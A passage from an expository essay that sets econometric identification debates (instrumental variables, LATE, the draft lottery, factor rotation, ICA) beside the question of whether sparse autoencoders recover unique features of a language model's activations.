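Suppose that 60 per cent of the switchers would otherwise have dropped out and gain $2,000 a year from the certificate, while 40 per cent would otherwise have graduated and lose $3,000. The estimate is $1,200 − $1,200 = 0, which suggests that the certificate has no effect, although a government could raise earnings by offering the exam only to people who had already left school. Monotonicity holds here because everyone who switches moves towards the certificate. A structural model can estimate the two shares, but separating the two effects requires a further assumption or unusually rich data, in which some people face conditions so extreme that they would almost never choose one of the three options.

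In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) defends the local average treatment effect (LATE). He grants that it is often not the effect researchers set out to estimate, and ranks instrumental variables a "distinct second best" to randomised experiments. But he argues that the data often cannot provide the effect they wanted. For example, the draft lottery can't show how military service would change the earnings of men too ill for the army to accept, because none of them serve, whatever the lottery result. Estimating an average effect for all men therefore requires an extra assumption, such as that service affects everyone equally. Imbens would report the local effect first, and any wider estimate separately with the assumptions behind it.

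He adds that the local effect can matter even when the average effect on everyone is unknown. In two hypothetical drug trials, half the patients would refuse the drug if offered it. In the first trial, the drug lowers survival among those who take it from 50 to 25 per cent, and 25 per cent of the refusers survive. In the second, it raises survival among those who take it from 25 to 50 per cent, and 75 per cent of the refusers survive. Nobody knows how the drug would have affected the refusers, so in both trials the average effect on all patients could be anything from −25 to +25 percentage points. A health ministry would still want to know whether the drug raised or lowered survival among those who took it.

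Whether a local effect is useful depends on what someone needs to know. A government that wants to compensate men for being drafted needs the effect on men who served because of the draft, which the lottery identifies, but a government planning to conscript everyone needs a different average. Imbens's reply therefore works for researchers who say which average they have estimated and why someone would want it, but not for those who start with a convenient instrument and treat the result as *the* effect of railway stations.

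### No design is free of assumptions

Keane, in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics*, argues that natural experiments cannot do what many economists came to expect of them, which is to reveal how people behave without much theory. Like Koopmans, he holds that data cannot identify a cause without assumptions, in this case about behaviour. He concludes that natural experiments require as many assumptions as structural models do, and that the difference is that structural modellers write theirs down.

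His main example is the draft lottery, which many economists regard as close to an ideal instrument. Suppose every man would earn $100 without military service. A fifth of men would gain $20 by serving, and they volunteer whatever their lottery number. The rest would lose $20 and serve only if drafted, and the army drafts one in five of those who are eligible. Average earnings are then $100.80 among eligible men and $104 among the others, and the shares who serve are 36 and 20 per cent. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in service gives −3.2 ÷ 0.16 = −$20. The lottery has worked perfectly, and −$20 is the correct effect for the men it brought into the army, but it is a poor estimate of the average effect of service across all men, which is −$12.

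Keane also describes a violation of the exclusion restriction that the usual test can miss. Men with low lottery numbers knew that the army might interrupt their careers, so they may have invested less in education and training even if they were never drafted. Angrist had sorted the 365 numbers into 73 groups of five and found no sign that the numbers affected earnings except through the chance of serving. But the test can miss this response to draft risk because it also depends on the chance of serving. If service costs a man $2,000 a year, and each percentage point of draft risk costs him another $5 a year in lost training, a group with a 10 per cent chance of serving earns $250 less on average, and a group with a 30 per cent chance earns $750 less. Both groups give an estimate of $2,500 for the cost of service, which is $500 too large, and the test detects no violation because the two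 estimates match.

In *Natural "Natural Experiments" in Economics*, Wolpin and Rosenzweig (2000) reviewed twenty studies that used natural events as instruments and found that the researchers often did not state the assumptions about behaviour, markets and technology that their interpretations required. Keane recounts that they thought the study of the draft lottery left out two assumptions. For its estimate to measure the effect of military experience itself, schooling must be unrelated to a man's lottery number, and his civilian experience must equal his age minus his years of school and service. Neither is likely to be exactly true. The draft interrupted some men's schooling, others studied longer to avoid it, and veterans received help with tuition. *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* examined four more cases in which a randomly assigned intervention gave an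 unbiased estimate only under further, problematic assumptions.

Imbens denies that design-based work avoids theory, since researchers justify an exclusion restriction with economic knowledge, not statistics. He also shows that a simple structural model of who joins the army already includes the assumptions behind the local effect and adds others, such as a normal distribution for the unobserved factors. A randomised experiment needs hardly any assumptions to test one narrow hypothesis, that the treatment had no effect on anyone. Researchers test it by working out how often random assignment alone would produce differences as large as those observed. The test does not depend on the distribution of the outcomes or on whether people affect one another, although estimating an *average* effect does require assumptions about how people affect one another.

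Keane is right that every causal estimate requires assumptions, but stronger claims require more of them. Random drawing is almost enough to support the claim that draft eligibility lowered earnings by $436. Attributing the loss to military service, which gives the estimate of $2,740, also requires the exclusion restriction. A researcher who claims that employers value military experience less than civilian experience must also rule out interrupted schooling, injuries and mental illness. Most of Keane's criticism applies to this last claim. He accepts much of Angrist's complaint that structural papers often put their identifying assumptions in footnotes or omit them, and he thinks structural modellers should put far more effort into checking their models.

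### Carrying a result to another setting

Sims returned to the debate in 2010 with *But Economics Is Not an Experimental Science*. He argued that natural experiments are not really experiments, and that enthusiasm for simple instrumental-variables methods had let researchers avoid hard problems of inference that anyone giving policy advice has to face. One such problem is that the advice usually concerns a place or policy that nobody has studied yet.

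In *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia* (2010), Leamer wrote the effect of a treatment as β₀ + β₁z, where z is the circumstances that change how well the treatment works. Randomisation balances z between the treated and untreated groups but does not reveal β₁, so a study measures the effect at its own mix of circumstances. To predict the effect elsewhere, a researcher has to know what z is and how much it matters. Leamer concluded that a good design cannot supply this knowledge without a model.

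An estimate from one policy may not apply to another, even in the same place. Keane's example is his own study with Raquel Bernal of day care and children's test scores. Their instrument was a set of changes in American welfare rules that pushed single mothers into work, and they found that a year of day care lowered scores by about 3 per cent. But a mother who uses more day care may also change how much time she gives her child when they are together and how much she spends on books and toys. The 3 per cent includes the effects of these adjustments. It is a reasonable forecast for another work requirement that doesn't change wages or the price of care. A day-care subsidy would change the price and therefore how mothers adjust, so the same figure could be wrong for a subsidy.

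Angrist and Pischke reply that all evidence is local, including the evidence that goes into structural models, and that the remedy is to collect more of it. The Tennessee experiment cut classes from about 25 pupils to 15, so its results may not apply to a cut from 40 to 30. But studies in several rich countries, covering different ages and class sizes, mostly find that removing ten pupils from a class raises individual scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. They acknowledge that some studies find no gain. They also concede that it is usually harder to establish why an effect occurs than whether it does, but note that doctors have long used treatments that worked before anyone understood them.

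Imbens offers a more formal answer that uses designs and models to check each other. Suppose California wants to know how demand for a good would respond to a one-dollar rise in a price cap. The true effect in each state is −10 + 0.1X, where X is average income in thousands of dollars. Tennessee, where X = 40, has run an experiment. In California, X = 60. Economists have also fitted a structural model to data from Connecticut, but their instrument is slightly flawed, so they get −11 + 0.1X.

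| | Tennessee | California |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −6 | −4 |
| Estimate from the Tennessee experiment | −6 | −6 |
| Prediction of the Connecticut model | −7 | −5 |

The experiment gives exactly the right effect for Tennessee, but its estimate for California is less accurate than the flawed model's. Only the experiment can reveal the flaw, though, because the model predicts −7 in a state where the experiment measured −6. More experiments in states with different incomes would gradually show how the effect depends on income, without any theory of demand. More observational studies might not help, since the same flaw could affect all of them and make them agree.

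This example shows that the objection is partly right, because applying the Tennessee result to California assumes that income doesn't matter. That assumption is also a model, and a poor one here. How much this matters in practice depends on the subject. Imbens expects a vaccine against one strain of HIV to work against the same strain on another continent, because the biology is stable, but he would not expect a school reform that worked in England to work the same way in the United States.

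Mergers are a hard case for both camps because regulators must usually decide before the merger happens. The standard method estimates how shoppers switch between products, assumes a form of competition between firms, and then simulates prices with and without the merger. Angrist and Pischke distrust this method because it needs so many assumptions, and prefer to study completed mergers. They praise a study of the Californian petrol company ARCO's takeover of the independent Thrifty stations. Prices at competitors near a Thrifty station moved in parallel with prices at stations further away before the takeover, and rose sharply after it. Another team could not reproduce the result with different data.

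Nevo and Whinston (2010), in *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics*, answered that a proposed merger is rarely much like past ones. The mergers available for study are also a selected group, because firms chose to attempt them and regulators let them through. A regulator therefore needs some model to predict the effects of a new merger from those of old ones. This seems right, but the models' record is mixed at best. Angrist and Pischke cite studies that compared merger simulations with direct estimates, and the simulations did poorly for airlines, motor oil, syrup and breakfast cereal. In a study of a new brand of toilet paper, one of three structural models came reasonably close. Angrist and Pischke want many more such comparisons before regulators rely on simulation.

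### Instruments defended by habit

Exclusion restrictions may get less scrutiny than the theory of research design requires. Deaton thinks this is partly because researchers confuse two properties of an instrument. An instrument is external if nothing in the system under study causes it. Estimation requires it to be exogenous, which means it must also be unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome. For example, an economist might use earthquakes as an instrument to estimate how railway stations affect poverty in Chinese cities. Pointing out that poverty doesn't cause earthquakes shows only that they are external. They aren't exogenous, because they destroy homes and factories as well as railway stations.

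Deaton finds the same mistake throughout the research on whether foreign aid makes economies grow. Donors give more to countries in trouble, so a plain regression tends to make aid look harmful. To get around this, almost every paper since the mid-1990s has used a country's population, or an indicator for being Egypt or a former French colony, as an instrument. Egypt receives a lot of American aid because of the Camp David accords with Israel, and Egypt's growth did not cause the accords. But the method also requires that being Egypt affect growth only through American aid, which Deaton says "makes no sense at all". He thinks later authors adopted these instruments largely without question. Angrist and Pischke cite one of the aid studies as an example of a good design applied to a big question.

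Weather, the instrument in the grain market, is now a popular instrument in many other settings. Mellon (2024), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, argues that this popularity is evidence against it. If one study uses rain as an instrument for income and another uses it for election turnout, rain might affect each study's outcome through the other's variable. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that they had linked to weather. Each is a possible violation of the exclusion restriction for a study that uses weather as an instrument for a different variable. Not all of them will matter in any given study, since a variable that rain affects is a problem only if it also affects the outcome. But in a sensitivity analysis, Mellon found that many of the violations could be large enough to overturn published results.

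Researchers can also assume out of habit that an instrument is independent. They have long treated the birth of twins as a random event that gives some families an extra child. In *The Twin Instrument*, Bhalotra and Clarke (2016) tested this assumption on records of more than 18 million births and found that twin births are not random. Healthier mothers are more likely to have twins, and their children might do better regardless of family size.

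Defenders of research design can fairly answer that these are failures to follow their advice. Angrist and Pischke say that calling a variable exogenous without strong evidence is no longer acceptable, and that a researcher using an instrument should look for other ways it could affect the outcome. Mellon did this, as did Bhalotra and Clarke, and they could do it because the instruments were simple and public. Compiling a similar list for the assumptions inside a large structural model would be much harder. Still, the advice had been available for years while these instruments spread. The common statistical check, which compares the estimates from several instruments, is no substitute for following it because, as Deaton notes, a set of invalid instruments can agree.

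When an instrument fails, its relation to the outcome may still be informative. Populous countries receive less aid per head, but Deaton reports that they grow as fast as small ones with similar investment, schooling and starting income. This doesn't show that aid is useless, because size may help growth in some other way, or aid may work badly in small countries. Economists and historians can investigate those possibilities without treating population size as an experiment.

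### Choosing questions to fit designs

The last objection is that the preference for clean designs leaves important questions unstudied. Lotteries and cut-offs arise for administrative reasons, so there is no reason to expect them where the most important questions are. If journals and universities reward clean designs, economists will study whatever those designs allow, and much of what they learn will be about minor questions. The journalist Noam Scheiber made this argument in *The New Republic* in 2007, complaining that young economists were studying television game shows instead of poverty and unemployment. Raj Chetty, an economist he interviewed, said that people were thinking less about the question than about the method.

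Angrist and Pischke reply that studying a narrow setting can help answer a broad question. In an experiment in Zurich, bicycle messengers received a higher rate of commission for one month and shifted their working hours into that month. This gave an estimate of how strongly labour supply responds to temporary wage changes, which matters for theories of the whole economy. Angrist and Pischke also cite design-based studies of the slave trade's effect on African growth and of climate change.

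These examples show that a design can address an important question, but they do not show that economists would have chosen the same questions without designs in mind. Imbens is more worried. He calls it the main concern about the whole movement that researchers may retreat from important questions that experiments can rarely or never settle, such as the effects of macroeconomic policy and of mergers. He also points out that scientists came to accept that smoking causes lung cancer without experimenting on people, although this took a long time, partly because R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had established the case for randomisation, objected.

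Ellis and Spiegler (2024), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, model how such choices accumulate. A researcher can study a question repeatedly, but each study needs an identifying assumption to give a definite answer. The researcher carries out a study only if its assumption seems plausible enough given current beliefs, and then updates those beliefs as if the assumption were exactly true. The updated beliefs affect which assumptions seem plausible next time, so two fields that begin with the same question can reach different beliefs depending on which studies came first. The model doesn't measure how often this happens in economics, but it gives a reason to worry about habits like the Egypt instrument, because once enough papers have accepted an assumption, their findings can make it look reasonable.

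Researchers can also choose among results, which is much the same complaint Leamer made in 1983. *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) examined more than 21,000 statistical tests from 25 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. The problem was worst in studies using instrumental variables, followed by those using difference-in-differences. The paper found no evidence that the problem was shrinking over time or that it was smaller in the five most prestigious journals.

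Published instrumental-variables estimates also tend to be less precise than they look. Young (2022), in *Consistency without Inference*, re-examined about 1,300 instrumental-variables regressions from 30 papers in the journals of the American Economic Association. The papers overstated how strongly their instruments were related to the treatment. In most cases, the estimate was too imprecise to show that the ordinary regression it was meant to correct was wrong. A believable exclusion restriction does not solve these problems.

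### What the dispute leaves standing

Economists on both sides use the word "credible", but a study can be credible in one respect and not in another. The Egypt instrument is used to estimate whether aid makes economies grow, which is what aid agencies want to know, but its restriction is convenient rather than believable. The draft lottery has a more believable restriction, but it identifies the effect of service only for the men who served because of their number. That effect is relevant to compensating conscripts, but it only approximates the effect of drafting everyone. A merger simulation can be applied to the specific merger a regulator is considering, and to others too, but it depends on a form of competition that the modeller may have assumed because the calculation needed one.

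Improving a study in one of these respects doesn't necessarily improve it in the others. If officials had mixed the capsules properly in the draft lottery, results based on it would have been easier to believe, but they would still have been about the same men.

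## How independence and sparsity assumptions single out one set of features

Defending an exclusion restriction takes detailed knowledge, such as which students could postpone the draft. Interpretability researchers seldom know this much about a network's hidden variables, because they don't know in advance what the variables are. They can instead assume, for example, that the variables are independent of one another or that most of them are zero on any given input, and then search for the description of the activations in which that assumption holds. Economists also use statistical restrictions like these, and the two fields rely on many of the same theorems.

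### Rotating uncorrelated factors

Factor analysis writes each observation x as As plus noise, where s lists the hidden factors and the matrix A mixes them. Many choices of A and s fit the data equally well, so statisticians usually require the factors to be uncorrelated, with a variance of one. This rules out stretching and skewing the factors, but not rotating them. With n factors and n observed variables, A contains n² unknown numbers, while the data provide only n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. Two factors therefore leave one number undetermined, the angle of rotation, and 100 factors leave 4,950.

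If the factors are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), the data cannot single out one set of them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why using the density of two independent Gaussian factors, which is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the distribution looks the same after any rotation. Suppose formality and positivity had this distribution across sentences. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, would have it too, so even unlimited text could not be used to distinguish one pair from the other.

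Economists know about this problem and often interpret their factors anyway. Freyaldenhoven (2020), in *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models*, quotes a well-known paper by Stock and Watson that warns that "detailed discussion of the individual factors is unwarranted" but then describes the first factor as mostly output and employment.

### Independence without Gaussian variables

Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. Two variables are uncorrelated if neither helps in a linear prediction of the other, but they are independent only if knowing one gives no information about the other. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined independent component analysis (ICA) as the search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. Principal component analysis, the older method, requires only that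 the components be uncorrelated.

For Gaussian variables the two requirements coincide, so ICA gains nothing. For other variables it removes the rotation. Let x₁ and x₂ be the result of rotating two independent variables, s₁ and s₂, through an angle θ. If x₁ and x₂ are also independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, and differentiating it once with respect to each must give zero. The calculation gives

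sin θ cos θ × (c₂(s₂) − c₁(s₁)) = 0,

where c₁ and c₂ are the second derivatives of the log densities of s₁ and s₂. The equation holds if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the variables or flips their signs. At any other angle, c₁(s₁) must equal c₂(s₂) for every combination of values, so both must be the same constant, and only a Gaussian density has a constant second derivative. This is the two-variable case of a proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues give for any number of variables with smooth densities. It allows at most one of them to be Gaussian. The order, sign and scale of the components remain open, but that is a far smaller equivalence class than all rotations.

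Koopmans's prankster shows what this means in a market. True demand was q = 10 − p + u and true supply was q = 2 + p + v, and his false versions had correlated shocks, which could expose him. Suppose now that u and v are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that he chooses his mixtures more carefully:

- false demand: q = 7.33 − 0.33p + (2u + v)/3
- false supply: q = −6 + 3p + (2v − u)

The slopes have the right signs and the false shocks are uncorrelated. If u and v are Gaussian, the false shocks are also independent, and nothing in the data can show that his curves are false. But if u and v are coin tosses, each equal to 1 or −1, a shock of 1/3 to the false demand curve always comes with a shock of −3 to the false supply curve. An investigator who believes that the shocks are independent can then reject the pair without using the weather or any other instrument.

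Mixtures tend to be more Gaussian than the signals that make them up, so ICA programs search for the least Gaussian directions in the data. Engineers use these programs to separate signals that were mixed during recording.

### Nonlinear mixing

The argument assumes that hidden variables combine linearly. If the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, independence no longer singles out one set of variables, as the mathematician Darmois showed in 1952. For example, if the observed variables are height and weight, we can keep height and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and the percentiles qualify as independent components. The same procedure also works starting from weight, or from any smooth combination of height and weight. *Nonlinear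 ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes this as an "absurd case", because any observed variable could count as an independent component.

Assuming non-Gaussian components does not help, since stretching each one separately can give it any distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. Locatello and colleagues published a variation in 2019, when many researchers hoped deep networks would learn to separate the underlying factors of images without labels. Popular models for this task assumed Gaussian factors, so they also had the rotation problem.

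Joshi and colleagues apply these results to interpretability and conclude that no unsupervised method can recover the hidden variables without additional structure. The linear representation hypothesis supplies some of that structure by excluding all nonlinear alternatives, so it is itself an identifying restriction. If it is false, methods that rely on it could recover the wrong variables. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, treats sparse linear features as a useful modelling assumption but warns that a network's real variables may lie on a curved surface instead.

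Researchers can also recover components that were mixed nonlinearly if they have richer data. If the components change over time, each must be independent of the others' past values as well as their present ones, which adds many constraints. The distribution of the components may also vary with an observed variable, such as the country a record comes from. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that enough such variation identifies the components, up to a separate stretching of each. The proofs assume that the mixing function is the same in every country, so the country can affect the data only through the components. This assumption is much like an exclusion restriction, and researchers would have to defend it in the same way.

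### Shocks to an economy

The vector autoregressions that Sims recommended also have a rotation problem. Their forecasting equations are identified, but economists want to know what each underlying shock does, and the forecast errors mix those shocks together.

Suppose the errors for share prices and consumer confidence each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. If an economist assumes that confidence doesn't affect share prices within the month, an unexpected rise of 1 in share prices raises confidence by 0.5. If she assumes instead that share prices don't affect confidence within the month, an unexpected rise of 1 in confidence raises share prices by 0.5. Both accounts fit the covariances exactly, and so do many others in which each variable affects the other. *Mechanism of information transmission from a spot rate market to crypto-asset markets* (2022) describes two usual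 solutions, which are to assume a causal order like this or to use restrictions from theory. *Inference in Panel SVARs with Two-Way Dependence* (2026) defines the remaining task as finding an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation with or without a reflection.

Economists began using independent component analysis (ICA) in 2017. If the true shocks are independent and at most one is Gaussian, a wrong ordering produces estimated shocks that are uncorrelated but still dependent, so economists can identify the right ordering from the data. Economic reasoning seems necessary only for naming the shocks afterwards.

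Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian (2022), in *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments*, object that this method makes a stronger assumption, independence, as well as using more of the information in the data. They give a case in which independence fails. Suppose each shock is its own random component multiplied by a level of turbulence that both shocks share, as they might in the Covid-19 recession. If turbulence is 1 in half the months and 3 in the other half, and the random components have a variance of 1, the average square of each shock is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The product of the two squares would average 25 if the shocks were independent, but it averages (1 + 81)/2 = 41 because large shocks arrive together.

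These shocks are uncorrelated, so an economist with a good instrument could still estimate their effects, but ICA may fail completely. If the random components are Gaussian, the shocks are non-Gaussian but their joint distribution is still circular, so a standard ICA estimator returns an essentially arbitrary rotation. Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that defining structural shocks as independent does not solve the problem, because ICA requires the independent components to enter the economy additively, and in this example they do not.

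Researchers can test for this failure, because the squares of independent shocks should be uncorrelated. When Montiel Olea and colleagues applied such a test to a standard model of American monetary policy, it rejected independence in some specifications but not others. The method also fails if the shocks are exactly Gaussian and is unreliable if they are nearly Gaussian, because it depends on third and higher moments, which are hard to estimate from a few hundred months of data.

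More recent methods make weaker assumptions. *Identification and Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models Using Higher-Order Cumulant Restrictions* (2025) drops even the requirement of zero correlation and instead imposes a condition on one higher-order moment. *Higher-order Moment Inequality Restrictions for SVARs* replaces exact equalities with inequalities and combines them with assumptions about the direction of an effect, which narrows the range of answers. But Montiel Olea and colleagues see an advantage in the older methods because economists have to defend their restrictions with knowledge of the economy. Independence needs that kind of defence too, since someone who knows about recessions has a reason to doubt it before running any test.

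### Sparse loadings

Freyaldenhoven uses sparsity for identification instead. In a factor model, a loading measures how strongly one observed variable responds to one factor. Some factors are local. A shock to a single industry, for example, has loadings of zero on all variables outside that industry.

An oil factor might have loadings (1, 1, 0, 0) on the share prices of two oil companies and two banks, and a banking factor (0, 0, 1, 1). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71). This removes the zeros and raises each factor's sum of absolute values from 2 to 2.83, but leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Choosing the rotation that minimises the sum of absolute values therefore recovers the original factors. Freyaldenhoven proves that this works more generally and illustrates it with 207 simulated variables and two factors, each affecting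 120 of them. Principal components gave loadings with no visible pattern, but the rotation with the smallest sum gave loadings close to the true ones.

The restriction is economically plausible because a shock to banks may well leave most other companies unaffected. It is also testable. If every factor affected every variable, even the sparsest rotation would have few loadings near zero, so Freyaldenhoven compared the number of small loadings with the number expected in that case. He found strong evidence of local factors in daily share returns and in American macroeconomic data.

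However, the method does not identify a factor that affects everything another factor affects. Suppose the true factors are a market-wide one with loadings (1, 1, 1, 1) and the oil factor, with loadings (1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the oil factor from the market-wide factor gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which is sparser than the market-wide factor, so the sparsest answer replaces the market-wide factor with a banking factor that does not exist. The oil factor is still correct. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) reports that the best-known condition for sparse loadings to be identifiable dates from 1956 and does not cover every case in which they are identifiable.

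### Two features that often occur together

Interpretability researchers usually assume instead that each input uses only a few features. They allow a feature direction to involve every number in the activation, but the list of feature strengths on an input, called its code, should be sparse.

Suppose two inputs each use one feature, so their codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The absolute values in each code sum to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both entries in each code have absolute value 0.71, and the sum rises to 1.41. Minimising the sum restores the original axes. A variable that is usually zero and occasionally large is also far from Gaussian, so the sparsity restriction is related to the one behind ICA. Rohe and Zeng (2022) argue that Thurstone's checks for sparse loadings were in effect tests for such heavy-tailed variables, which identify the axes in a broad class of models.

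Minimising the absolute sum gives an answer even when the features are not sparse. If the network's real codes were (1, 1) and (1, −1), with both features always active, the same 45-degree rotation would turn each into a code with a single non-zero entry of size 1.41. Each code's absolute sum would fall from 2 to 1.41, so a researcher would report the wrong axes.

Assuming sparsity can single out the wrong features even if the true codes are fairly sparse. In this example, feature *a* means that a text is in French, and feature *b* means that it is a legal document. The two occur together, each at strength 1, in half the inputs, and each occurs alone in a quarter. The table compares three dictionaries that reproduce every activation exactly. Its last column assumes that *a* and *b* are perpendicular and scales each dictionary direction to length one.

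| Dictionary | Entries used for both | For *a* alone | For *b* alone | Average entries | Average absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} (true) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {*a* + *b*, *a*} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| {*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |

The true dictionary uses the most nonzero coefficients of the three. The dictionary {*a* + *b*, *a*} can represent an English legal document only as "French legal document" minus "French". Forbidding negative coefficients rules this dictionary out, and minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values would also rule it out in this example. Neither change rules out {*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*}, which uses only positive coefficients and has the smallest value on both measures. A researcher who accepts this dictionary will believe that the network has a separate feature for French legal documents. She will also misread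 the entry for French, which is active only when the text isn't legal, and so for only a third of the French texts.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give a reason for forbidding negative coefficients that is unrelated to uniqueness. They imagine a model that combines "muddy footprint" and "broken window" to predict the word "burglary". The coefficients should be positive, they argue, because the opposite of such a feature would often be a different or contradictory concept. This is reasonable for footprints, but less so for a quantity like positivity, whose opposite lies on the same scale. A dictionary without negative coefficients needs two opposed directions to represent it, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs.

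### When a dictionary is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sparse codes can identify a dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries. Suppose that activations have the form y = Az, where the columns of A are m directions and each code z has at most k non-zero entries. Their theorem uses three conditions:

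- Sparse codes: k is smaller than m, so no input uses the whole dictionary.
- Well-separated directions: two different codes with at most k non-zero entries never produce the same activation. Any 2k of the directions must then be linearly independent, or all of them if there are fewer than 2k.
- Rich combinations: for every set of k features, the data include many inputs that use exactly that set, with strengths varied enough that any k of these codes are linearly independent.

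Under these conditions, any other dictionary of m directions that reproduces the data with equally sparse codes must be the same dictionary, reordered and rescaled. If strengths are drawn at random, k + 1 inputs for each set of k features are enough to guarantee this. With 100 features, that is 646,800 inputs if three are active at a time and about 452 million if five are. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extend the result to noisy data and show that not every set of features has to appear. They also cover the criterion in the table, minimising the average number of entries.

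A dictionary containing only *a* and *b* can't meet the first condition, because some inputs use both features. Even in a dictionary large enough for two active features to count as sparse, the example breaks the condition on rich combinations. French and legal always occur together at equal strength, so all their joint codes lie along a single line, and one new direction, *a* + *b*, can replace the pair.

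Varying the strengths fixes this problem. If a text can be strongly French and only slightly legal, a multiple of *a* + *b* no longer reproduces it. Nearly all inputs with both features then need two entries from each of the three dictionaries. The average stays at 1.5 for the true dictionary and rises to 1.75 for {*a* + *b*, *a*}. It rises to 1.5 for {*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*}, so the extra direction no longer lowers the average.

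Whether one set of features can be singled out in this example depends on how the strengths of French and legal vary when they occur together. It is not enough for each feature to sometimes occur without the other. Nelson and colleagues state a condition of this sort, as one of several, for sparse autoencoders, and the example satisfies it because French and legal each occur alone in a quarter of the inputs.

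Uniqueness also depends on limiting the dictionary's size. Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers only dictionaries with the same number of directions, so it doesn't apply when comparing {*a*, *b*} with {*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*}. Garfinkle and Hillar allow a somewhat larger dictionary, which may recover only some of the true directions, but they say that some upper limit is necessary. Without one, a dictionary could contain a separate direction for every input and describe each input with a single entry. An interpretability researcher who chooses the dictionary's size without knowing how many features the network has is therefore assuming something about that number.

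### Reasons to expect sparse variables

The theorems show what follows if a network's variables are sparse, but not whether they are. Song calls sparsity the "Identifiability Constraint" that lets researchers prefer one coordinate system to its infinitely many rotations. Sparsity does this, but its usefulness for choosing coordinates isn't evidence that the network's variables are sparse, and by the standard of Koopmans and Reiersol it isn't an acceptable reason to assume they are.

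A better reason to assume sparsity is that text covers many subjects, such as burglaries, French verbs and contract law, but most sentences involve very few of them. This resembles Freyaldenhoven's argument about industries, and it is plausible for features that stand for specific topics. It is much weaker for variables that apply to every input, such as a word's position in its sentence or the formality of the writing. If the network represents these for every input, they are not sparse, and a method that assumes they are may split each one into several features. The argument is also about the concepts people use to describe text, and the network may compute with different variables.

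Limited space is another reason to expect features to be sparse. Chen and colleagues consider networks that represent more features than an activation has dimensions, which they treat as a way of increasing capacity. The features' directions then cannot all be linearly independent, so later layers can tell which features are active when only a few are, but not when many are. Compressed sensing theory, which Hillar and Sommer build on, shows that the number of dimensions needed to recover a code with k of m features active grows only in proportion to k log(m/k). So if a network really has more features than dimensions and later layers can read them reliably, few can be active at a time. But this argument depends on the network having that many separate features, and researchers often use sparse methods to count them. It also gives no reason to expect the network's most heavily used variables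 to be sparse.

Neuroscience has provided independent support for some features found by assuming sparsity. Garfinkle and Hillar recall that when researchers learned sparse dictionaries for small patches of natural images, the entries resembled the patterns to which cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond. Different algorithms and image collections gave similar entries. The agreement among algorithms is limited evidence because they all assumed sparsity and could share the same error, but the recordings from the cortex did not depend on that assumption.

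Sparse codes from a trained sparse autoencoder are not evidence that the network's own variables are sparse, because training makes the codes sparse either way. Joshi and colleagues write that such a model describes a sparse basis without establishing that it is unique. Freyaldenhoven's test is more informative because it can give a negative result. It checks whether the data have a sparser description than they would if there were no local factors. A researcher could run a similar check on a network by comparing the autoencoder's codes with those that the same training produces on artificial activations with the same covariances but no underlying sparse variables.

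## Whether trained sparse autoencoders meet the conditions for unique features

The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries are mostly about dictionaries that reproduce every activation exactly. A researcher studying a language model has a dictionary that one training run happened to produce and that reproduces the activations only roughly. Whether the theorems apply to this dictionary depends on how the researcher built and trained it.

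### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, turns it into a code a, and turns the code back into a reconstruction x̂:

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned centre, b_dec, and multiplies the result by a matrix to get one score for each dictionary entry. It then adds an offset to each score and applies σ, which sets most of the scores to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each of the dictionary's directions (the columns of W_dec) by its code value, sums the results and adds b_dec back.

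Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise |x − x̂|² + λS(a), where S penalises codes that are not sparse. In the original design, σ replaces negative scores with zero and S is the sum of the code values. That penalty also shrinks the values of features that are present. TopK, a later design, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest scores on each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

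All these designs impose much the same restrictions:

- Linearity: the decoder can only add directions together, so it has to piece together a curved arrangement, such as a circle of weekdays, from several of them.
- Sparsity level: the researcher sets k or λ, and so controls the average number of active entries per input, known as L0.
- Dictionary size: the researcher also fixes the number of entries before training.
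- Non-negative codes: an entry can be active or absent, but never negative.
- Encoder form: the encoder computes all the scores in one pass, without checking whether two entries account for the same part of the activation.

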